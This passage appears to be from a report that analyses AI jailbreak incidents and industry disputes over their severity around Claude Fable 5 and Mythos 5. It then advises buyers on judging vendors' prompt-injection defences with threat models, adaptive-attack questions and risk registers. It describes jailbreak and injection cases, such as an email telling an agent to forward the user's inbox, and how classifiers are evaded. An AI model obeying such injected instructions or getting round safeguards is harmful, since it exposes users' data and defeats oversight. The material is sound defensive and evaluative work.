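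On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

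### Universal and narrow jailbreaks as test targets

Someone testing for universal jailbreaks looks for one technique that unblocks many forbidden tasks. Someone testing for narrow ones counts a task as broken if any technique unblocks it. As before, let s(x, a) be 1 if attack a achieves task x, and 0 if it fails:

breadth of the best technique = max over a of [Σ s(x, a) ÷ number of tasks]

share of tasks that can be unblocked = Σ [max over a of s(x, a)] ÷ number of tasks

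The sums run over every task x. The first figure is never higher than the second and can be much lower. Suppose there are 20 forbidden tasks, and testers find 20 techniques that each unblock a different one. The best technique has a breadth of 5 per cent, so the testers can truthfully report that they found no universal jailbreak. But an attacker who knew all 20 techniques could get help with every task.

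Concentrating on breadth makes sense because a serious cyberattack usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. A universal jailbreak lets an attacker use one technique throughout. Without one, the attacker may need a new technique for each step, which takes more work and gives the company more chances to notice. Anthropic said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to catch successful attacks quickly. It kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

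This strategy gives less protection against an expert who wants help with only one step of an attack, because one narrow jailbreak may be enough.

Whether red-teamers find a universal jailbreak also depends on the methods available at the time. CNAS reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic defence withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that lets black-box attackers measure near misses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The models and defences differed, but a few hours of red-teaming with a better method may be a stronger test than a thousand hours with an older one.

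"Universal" doesn't have an agreed definition either. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic and other companies are trying to write one. Until they do, a tester could call a technique universal if it works on half of a list of forbidden tasks, while the vendor requires it to work on nearly all of them.

### What each side counted as a failure

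Anthropic mainly argued that the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company found the same vulnerabilities with weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that almost no company could release a new model if regulators recalled models over narrow jailbreaks.

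In this threat model, an attacker succeeds only by getting something that other available models wouldn't provide. That is a reasonable way to estimate added risk. Blocking a task on Fable 5 does little to stop criminals who can use another model, but it inconveniences people who want to repair their own software.

The comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which weakens the argument. Weaker models could find those flaws, but they might miss flaws that Fable 5 would find if someone used the same technique on different code. Testers could investigate this by applying the technique to software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can detect and checking whether the classifiers intervened, but *Redeploying Fable 5* does not describe such a test.

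The government explained much less. Its order cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern, and by that evening officials had given the company only verbal evidence. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These statements don't explain how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension.

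Even so, Anthropic's own rules partly support the government's concern. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic said it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't easily find them. Its rule on developing exploits has no such exception, so the safeguards apparently should have blocked the exploit code in Amazon's report, even if weaker models could write it. Officials also couldn't be sure how far the technique would extend, and the model behind the safeguards was exceptionally capable at hacking. Under those conditions, a single confirmed failure can justify urgent investigation.

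The breadth of the response is harder to justify. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards to get past, and it cut off every harmless use of both models. Poireault notes that by 15 June some cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban.

CNAS argues that the government needs a permanent process for such reports. Officials would reproduce the attack, try variations, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response proportionate to the danger. These tests would address both Anthropic's question about other models and the government's question about how far the bypass extends.

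Leaving the decision to developers also causes problems. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious their findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release, and even its staff have had mixed experiences.

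### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for hacking requests have to separate activities that look alike. A request to find a flaw in some code could come from the programmer responsible for it or from someone planning to break in. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system. The classifiers should block all of it.
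- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or testing a company's network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work legitimately, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
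- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing security updates. The classifiers aren't meant to block this, although they sometimes do.

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. If they blocked only requests that looked clearly dangerous, a small mistake could let a dangerous one through, whereas with a margin the same mistake is more likely to let through a harmless one. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

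A larger margin can block many more harmless requests because they greatly outnumber harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose users send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier misses 5 of the harmful requests and blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. With a larger margin, it misses only 1 but blocks 3 per cent. The larger margin therefore stops 4 more harmful requests and blocks 1,998 more harmless ones, or about 500 false alarms for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful requests could do.

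Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which makes the blocks less disruptive because the user still gets an answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, complains that users couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own documentation, but adds that Opus 4.8 handled the questions well. The reviewer had otherwise not triggered the classifiers. Programmers working on security would probably trigger them much more often, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

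A large margin also complicates the counting of jailbreaks, because somebody could find a way past the classifier for any harmless request it blocks. If testers count every evaded block as a success, a company that widens its margin may appear to have more jailbreaks, even though fewer dangerous requests get through.

The opposite problem arises when the company decides what counts as harmful. Anthropic places all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June in its minor category, in which a user reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, but not the core harmful behaviour. That may be correct, but a company that draws the boundary after seeing an attack can almost always draw it so that the attack looks minor. Testers and vendors can avoid this by agreeing before the test which outputs count as harmful.

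### The claim of "over 99%"

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide information, but not enough to help an attacker.

This result covers one known technique, which Anthropic built the classifier to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* accurately describes the fix as a single filter tuned to that technique. The figure is good evidence that someone who copied Amazon's method would now usually fail, but like any test on known attacks, it is very weak evidence about someone who starts with a different method.

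The result is hard to interpret even as a test of the known technique, because *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't give the number of cases or explain how much they differed. They might have been close copies of Amazon's prompts, or the testers might have changed the programming language, the type of flaw and the stated purpose. The post also doesn't describe anyone trying to adapt the technique to the new classifier. Amazon's researchers would have been a natural choice for this, since they had already bypassed the previous version.

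Anthropic also admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from blocking more requests of every kind rather than from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

CAISI, part of the department that imposed the export controls, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new versions "extraordinarily strong". If so, their verdict doesn't explain why the government suspended one version and approved the other. The two decisions make more sense if officials cared mainly about the specific bypass, while CAISI's researchers judged the safeguards overall.

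Later evidence about the overall strength of the safeguards is more informative. On 29 July, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This supports Anthropic's view that its defences were strong by the industry's standards. But FAR.AI was looking for reliable help with attacks, so a bypass as limited as Amazon's might not have counted.

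### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it drafted with partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

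| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | The technique works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique works within a try or two and takes little skill | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
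| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

The total determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (no severity, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level represents a danger several times greater than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Assessors can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

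Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when supposedly no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same discovery today would bring no gain, and its severity would drop to CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

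According to Anthropic, every capability revealed by the Amazon bypass was available from other models, so the bypass would presumably have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0. The scale turns Anthropic's position in the June dispute into a general rule. An official who considers a safeguard's failure serious in itself would reject that rule, so the scale alone can't settle the disagreement.

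Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other models also means that the rating changes when those models change. If a competitor releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks on Fable 5 are rated less severe, although Fable 5 is no safer. If several companies' models had the same weakness, each company could point to the others and call its own jailbreak harmless. That claim would be accurate about the risk each model adds, but not about the risk from all of them together.

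The discoverability axis is useful for deciding what to fix first, but less useful for judging how secure a product is. A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately can have a discoverability score of zero, but someone else may find the same technique independently, as attackers often do with software flaws.

The draft covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply to help with biological weapons or to fraud that involves no malware. It also doesn't cover prompt injection. CNAS proposes a different set of four axes, and one of them, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's scale. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one reply from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's task, which could matter a lot for a cyberattack with many steps.

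The scale grades jailbreaks that people have already found, so it can't show whether a product with no reported jailbreaks is very secure or hasn't been examined closely.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November. The system grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. This suggests that the general approach has gained support beyond Anthropic and its original partners, though governments may not use the ratings when they decide whether to suspend a model.

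### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

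The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Some news reports confused this delay with the release pause. Anthropic delayed the training to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy the model. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Neither decision affected models already available, including Fable 5.

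The release pause follows from the threat model that Anthropic defended in June. Anthropic's case for Fable 5 relied heavily on the fact that weaker models could do everything the known jailbreaks had revealed. That argument becomes harder to make as a model gets further ahead of others, because even a narrow bypass might reveal something that no other model can do. A classifier that was good enough for one model could therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if it misses the same share of attacks.

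Anthropic could compensate by widening the safety margin again, but this would block even more harmless requests. To avoid that, it needs classifiers that better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It will also have to decide which test would show that they have improved enough. Amodei wants legislation that would take part of this decision away from developers by requiring testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

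## What should a buyer ask a vendor about its security tests?

Vendors usually advertise a percentage without describing the attacker used in the test. A buyer can get most of the missing information by asking ten questions. The first few are about the test's design, because the details of the results matter much less if nobody tried to beat this particular defence.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) answers some of these questions well and others poorly. In auto mode, a classifier decides, instead of the user, whether each action by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may go ahead. Before making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack it with prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

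### Ten questions

**1. What attacker did you assume?** A thorough test can still address the wrong threat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a red team testing a bank. Lockpicks would help the team test the building, but would look suspicious if the team were testing whether it could trick the staff. Similarly, a filter that stops users' jailbreaks may do nothing to stop attacks sent by email.

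The buyer should ask for the threat model that the testers wrote before they began. A strong answer names the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and defines a successful attack precisely enough that one would disprove the vendor's claim. A vendor who replies that the product covers every category on an industry list has not described an attacker. *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil*, by Gray Swan, which has its own AI security business, advises buyers to notice whether the vendor asks what the buyer's agent does. The question matters because a hijacked coding agent and a hijacked customer-service chatbot can do very different damage.

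**2. Did anyone design attacks to beat this defence?** In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, researchers at FAR.AI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, built and attacked a defence with several layers. Conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack designed to break one layer at a time succeeded 71 per cent of the time.

Useful evidence includes an account of how the testers changed their attacks after the defence blocked them, with the success rates before and after. A claim such as "We test against 50,000 attacks" doesn't show whether the testers adapted any of them. Anthropic had no access to the 72 scenarios, so it couldn't have trained on them, but the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a later targeted attack on one of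 those newer models in auto mode succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts.

**3. Who ran the tests, and who paid?** Whoever controls a test can choose easy attacks, stop early or withhold a bad result. The buyer needs to know who the tester was, what scope was agreed and who decided what to publish. "Independently validated" is an evasive answer if the vendor doesn't name the tester. A strong answer lets the buyer speak to the tester.

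Anthropic disclosed that it had commissioned the work from Trajectory Labs. The customer normally chooses what to test, though that doesn't make the result wrong. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack using a malicious software package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop.

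**4. What could the testers see, and how much time and computing power did they have?** To show how hard the testers tried, the vendor should give their level of access, hours, experience and number of queries, and name any AI model that wrote the attacks. A vendor that only describes them as "a world-class red team" hasn't answered the question. Even thousands of hours may mean little if the testers used old methods.

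A different test of auto mode produced a figure well above zero. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find actions the classifier would wrongly approve. The classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic warns that these rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately difficult. That difficulty makes the rates more informative for a buyer worried about determined attackers.

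**5. How many attempts did the attacker have at each scenario?** The buyer should ask for the attacker's success rate after one attempt and after more, such as 10 and 100, and ask whether the attacker could learn from failures. An evasive vendor gives one percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.

Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times. The repeats show how consistently the models resisted, but they don't add new situations to the test. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 4.1 per cent of scenarios.

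An attacker can also spread an attempt over a long conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security, found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time with a single message and 24.68 per cent of the time over several. For one Amazon model, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower over several messages than with one, so a buyer can't estimate either rate from the other.

**6. Which goals and techniques succeeded?** An average can hide one goal that attackers achieve every time. The vendor should be able to supply a table of attempts and successes for each goal and each technique, including techniques that never worked. It can do this without revealing the text of any attack. A security score out of 100 is a poor substitute if the vendor won't explain how to reproduce it.

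**7. How much legitimate work does the defence block?** Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) notes that some vendors claim 95 to 98 per cent accuracy or more. Accuracy can be misleading when attacks are rare. If 1 email in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9 per cent accurate.

The buyer needs to know both the share of attacks that the defence stops and the share of harmless inputs that it blocks, measured at the same threshold. For agents, the vendor should also compare how many tasks the agent finishes with and without the defence. Anthropic's post offers weak evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks. It reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, but this figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

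**8. Which version and configuration did you test?** Changing one setting can greatly change the result. Cisco found that switching on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by almost 45 percentage points. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit security project, recommends testing with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. A strong answer lists each of these and includes results from a run with the defence switched off.

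Anthropic did both, so a buyer can work out what the safeguards contributed. Without them, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. The classifier therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the zero in auto mode is mainly evidence about the models. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a comparable safeguard cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, a much larger effect even though the final rate was higher.

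**9. What did the test leave out?** The OWASP guide advises testers to report gaps in coverage as findings, so the buyer should expect a list of specific omissions, such as attachments, images or languages other than English, with a reason for each. A claim of complete coverage is a bad sign. For example, Anthropic disclosed that the test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection and did not cover safeguards built into either company's browser extension.

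**10. What has changed since the test?** The vendor should supply the test date, a list of later changes to the product, and the results of any retest. "We monitor threats continuously" doesn't show whether anyone repeated the test. Anthropic warned in its August post that OpenAI had updated its safeguard the week before, which might change the comparison. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps, but the August figures apply only to Claude Code. Buyers of those other apps should ask for new results.

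### A one-page threat-model statement

The left column below is a form for the vendor to complete. The right column shows how the fictional vendor of the email filter might honestly fill it in, with some more invented details.

| Please state | Fictional vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| Product, version and settings | Email filter 3.2, at the default blocking threshold |
| System it protects | An agent that summarises and searches mail, and drafts and sends replies |
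| Attacker's goals | 20 goals, including forwarding private mail and changing payment details |
| Attacker's knowledge | None; the attacks are older than the filter |
| Attacker's access | Can send email to the user; can't see the filter's verdicts or the agent's replies |
| Attacker's budget | 50 fixed emails for each goal; no rewriting after a block |
| What counts as success | The filter lets the email through; we did not run the agent |
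| Source of the attacks | Public collections; we removed exact copies of our training data, but not near copies |
| Testers and funding | Our own staff, at our expense |
| Results | 2 of 1,000 emails got through, using 1 of 50 techniques and achieving 2 of 20 goals |
| Cost to legitimate use | The filter blocked 30 of 2,000 genuine emails (1.5 per cent); we have no figures for the agent's tasks |
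| What the test left out | Adaptive attackers, attachments, images, linked pages and languages other than English |
| Date and later changes | March 2026; we retrained the filter in September and have not repeated the test |
| Claim we will stand behind | Version 3.2 stops most copied injections in plain English email |
| Name, role and signature | Head of product security |

The completed form makes the product look worse than "0.2 per cent" does, but it helps the buyer decide. A company that mainly wants to stop copied attacks might still buy the filter after a retest of the current version. A company whose agent handles invoices would see that the vendor has no evidence about a fraudster who rewrites an email until it works, or about instructions in an attached invoice.

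The buyer should read the final claim most closely. If the vendor advertises that it stops prompt injection in general, but will sign only a promise to stop copied injections in plain English, the buyer can conclude that the tests support only the narrower promise.

### Published question lists

Several organisations have published questions for buyers. Some ask how well a product withstands an attacker who adapts, while others ask only whether the vendor has a testing process.

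| Source | Does it ask about adaptive attacks? | Possible commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| *Researchers broke every AI defense they tested* | Yes, in two of seven questions | News article; quotes a security vendor's executive |
| Mindgard | Yes, in one of five | Sells security testing |
| NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* | Partly; it asks about evasion, but its baseline is known attacks | Tests security products; contributors work for F5, AWS and Microsoft, which sell filters or cloud services |
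| Zeltser | No, but he asks for evidence behind each claim | Co-maintains a catalogue of AI security products |
| Cloud Security Alliance | No; it asks for a process that assesses threats | Industry association |
| OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* | Partly; it looks for original, repeated attacks | Non-profit project |

The first article is a repost, apparently from VentureBeat. Its questions are based on the study in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences. They include how often attackers succeed when they know how the defence works and have time to revise their attacks, and how the vendor tests against such attackers.

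The other five questions mostly concern features, such as whether the product decodes disguised text or remembers earlier messages. A vendor could answer all five well and still sell a weak defence. Many of the injections that beat the classifiers in that study read like ordinary company policies, so they contained no disguised text to decode.

Mindgard's list is closer to the ten questions above and also covers independent validation and testing in the buyer's own environment. But its examples of adaptive attacks are techniques, such as spreading an attack over several messages, and a vendor could run a fixed set of these without adapting any of them. Buyers using this list should add a question about what the testers did after each failed attack.

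The NSS Labs paper lists dozens of questions, some on matters outside attack testing, such as whether a filter that stops responding blocks everything or lets everything through. It says vendors should disclose their methods, the limits of their coverage and their false alarms. But the detection rate it tells buyers to expect is for "known attack patterns", so a product could meet that standard with a purely static test.

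Zeltser's five buying questions, published in August 2026, help a buyer identify what a product is before asking how strong it is. They cover which AI asset it protects, whether it works alone, which features exist today, whether the buyer already owns something equivalent, and what evidence supports the claims. In a companion guide, Zeltser reports that about a third of the coverage claims in his catalogue concern something other than a product's main purpose. These questions are therefore worth asking first, but a vendor could answer all five without mentioning an adaptive attacker.

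Large companies often send suppliers a standard questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has self-assessment questions with space for justification and evidence. It accompanies a set of security requirements, which contains 247 control objectives in 18 areas according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

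Two of those requirements concern attacks on models. One requires a process for assessing the threats to each model, and the other requires measures to make the model more resistant. Under the alliance's guidance, auditors should look for red-team exercises, updates when new attack techniques appear, and a record of any loss of performance. Neither requirement sets a minimum strength for the attacker or a maximum success rate for attacks, so a vendor that ran a weak test every year could probably satisfy both. A buyer can ask for the threat-model statement in the space for evidence.

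OWASP's criteria are for choosing a company or tool to do the testing. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* lists the criteria's main warning signs, including stock jailbreaks presented as original work, one-click testing and claims of complete coverage. Good signs include custom tests that find something new, reproducible results, and people checking the most serious findings. The criteria could also help a buyer judge the tester a filter vendor has hired.

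usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review by a German firm that sells penetration tests, finds the guide useful but thinks it gives automated tools too much prominence. It also objects that the guide concentrates on AI and neglects the websites, apps and databases around it. The second objection agrees with what Microsoft's red team found in its own products. The first may also be right, but it favours the expert human testing that usd sells.

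Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* describes a sales pitch in which a company uses automated red-teaming to show that a customer's model will misbehave, then offers its own filter as the solution. Schulhoff, who helped to break the twelve defences, argues that such red-teaming always works because current language models share the same weaknesses. The demonstration therefore shows that the customer has a problem, but not that the filter solves it. The customer should ask the company to attack the model again with the filter on, using attacks adapted to the filter.

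### When the vendor won't share details

Vendors have some good reasons to keep test details secret. Disclosing a working attack before the vendor has fixed the weakness could help criminals. Publishing a test set makes it less useful, because developers can train on it. A full test report may contain trade secrets or another customer's data.

These reasons justify withholding the text of attacks and some technical settings, but not the rest of the statement. A criminal gains little from learning that the testers had 100 attempts or that the vendor paid them. Even the design of a defence may be less useful to an attacker than vendors suppose. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON in most scenarios without using knowledge of its design.

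If the vendor still objects, the buyer can propose a confidential review, in which its security staff sign a non-disclosure agreement and read the full report, with the attack text removed if necessary. They can also ask to see logs, choose a few failed attacks and watch the vendor run them again. This takes little work and can answer most of the ten questions, but if the original test was weak, the review won't show how well the defence resists stronger attacks.

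An independent tester can produce new evidence while keeping the attacks secret from both the buyer and the vendor. Apollo Research did something similar with auto mode. It showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks so that the company could improve the classifier, then retested with another set that Anthropic never saw. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic could not have produced this result by fixing only the attacks it had been shown.

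For a security test to help a buyer, the tester should send its results directly to the buyer, including any successful attacks. The buyer and vendor need to agree on the threat model and the definition of success before the test. The vendor may remove attack text from the report, but not the number of attempts or successes. The buyer should also ask how long the tester keeps prompts and replies, and whether it sends them to another company's model.

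The third possibility is for the buyer to run its own trial. Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on buying, suggests access to a trial environment for innovative AI purchases. The buyer of an email filter could connect the filter to a copy of its own agent, fill the inbox with invented messages, and give a few people a week to hijack the agent. They should run the same attacks with the filter on and off, and send them by email so that the attacks pass through every layer of the real system. The buyer must first get the vendor's written permission, because an unauthorised attack on the vendor's service could be illegal.

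A trial can answer questions that no general test can, such as whether the filter blocks the buyer's own invoices. The buyer's staff may not be very good attackers, though. If they break the defence within a week, a criminal probably could too, but if they fail, the buyer still needs evidence from someone more skilled.

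## How can procurement deal with attacks nobody has tested?

Even a vendor that answers every question honestly will not have tested every attack. In its threat-model statement, the fictional vendor admitted that nobody had tested its email filter against attachments, images, linked pages or attackers who rewrite their emails. The buyer should record each of these as unknown, never as passed. If a purchasing form has only one box for security and someone enters "0.2 per cent", later readers will probably assume that the figure covers attachments too.

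A product may still be acceptable when some attacks on it haven't been tested. The decision depends on how much harm a successful attack could do and whether the buyer can limit that harm.

### A register of threats

The buyer can keep a register with one row for each threat, meaning an attacker's goal and the route they would take to reach it. Theft of private mail through the text of an email needs a separate row from theft through an attachment, because a test of one says little about the other. Each row gets one of four evidence grades:

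- Excluded by design: the system has no means of doing what the attacker wants, and the buyer has checked this. A threat that the vendor merely left out of its tests doesn't qualify.
- Adaptive test: capable testers designed attacks against this defence, in its current version and configuration, and failed.
- Static test: known attacks failed against the current version.
- None: nobody has tested the threat, or only on an older version or a different configuration.

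If a test found that an attack works, the row records a known weakness, and the buyer should assume that real attackers will find it too.

The buyer then grades the harm. Minor harm is easy to notice and undo. Serious harm means losing money or customers, but the company can recover. Severe harm is irreversible or more than the company could absorb.

A simple calculation links the two grades. Let *L* be the loss if the attack succeeds, *q* the highest chance of success within a year that the evidence leaves open, and *T* the largest expected yearly loss that the buyer will tolerate from one threat. The buyer can accept the threat if:

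*q* × *L* ≤ *T*

With no evidence, *q* is 1, because nothing rules out success. A static test barely lowers *q* for an attacker who adapts. An adaptive test can lower it, but only as far as its sample size allows. Suppose the buyer sets *T* at £20,000:

| Loss if the attack succeeds | Highest acceptable *q* | Independent attackers who must all fail, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 100% | 0 |
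| £100,000 | 20% | 14 |
| £5 million | 0.4% | 748 |

Each attacker in the last column would have to match a real one in skill and in the number of attempts they might make in a year. A company could organise a trial with 14 such attackers, but not with 748. Testing can therefore show whether a defence is good enough against some serious threats, but for severe ones the buyer has to reduce the possible loss. The figures are rough because real attackers may be better than the testers. Ten threats that each just meet the limit could also cost £200,000 a year between them.

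This gives a decision for each combination:

| Evidence | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by design | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Adaptive test | Accept | Accept and monitor | Restrict |
| Static test | Accept | Test first | Restrict |
| None | Accept | Test first | Do not buy |

"Test first" means keeping the feature off until it passes an adaptive test. "Restrict" means limiting the system so that a successful attack would do less harm, then grading the row again. "Do not buy" applies to the feature that creates the threat, or to the whole product if the vendor can't switch that feature off. It is stricter than "restrict" because, when not even a static test has been done, an opportunist might succeed with a copied attack, and any restriction would have to withstand far more attacks.

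### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, unlike comparable attacks on databases, because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

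He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He recommends ordinary software controls that limit what the system can do, and distrusts products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

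David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. A stranger can't search a company's old mail, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

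- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

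Each option leaves some risk. For example, an attacker could take over a trusted sender's account. Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that the rule doesn't prevent less severe effects such as false information in an answer. False information could be very costly for some companies, since an agent that can read mail but not send it could still give the accounts department a fraudster's bank details.

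The fictional buyer can apply the rule by giving its agent two modes. In the first, the agent can reply to a sender on its own, but it sees only that conversation. In the second, it can search old mail, but a person must approve the reply. The buyer must start a new session when it switches from the second mode to the first, or private information could remain in the agent's working text.

Permissions should cover individual actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that access to a system doesn't determine what an agent may do there. An email login, for example, may let its owner read, send and delete messages. To check a restriction on deleting email, the buyer can ask the agent, as a normal user, to delete a test message. If the agent succeeds, the system's design doesn't prevent deletion.

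### Approvals, trials and staged release

Approval works best for a small number of irreversible actions. If the agent sends 200 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approving all of them would take 100 minutes. If only 30 replies draw on old mail, approving those would take 15 minutes. The approval screen needs to show the real recipient and the full text, since a hijacked agent might write a misleading summary.

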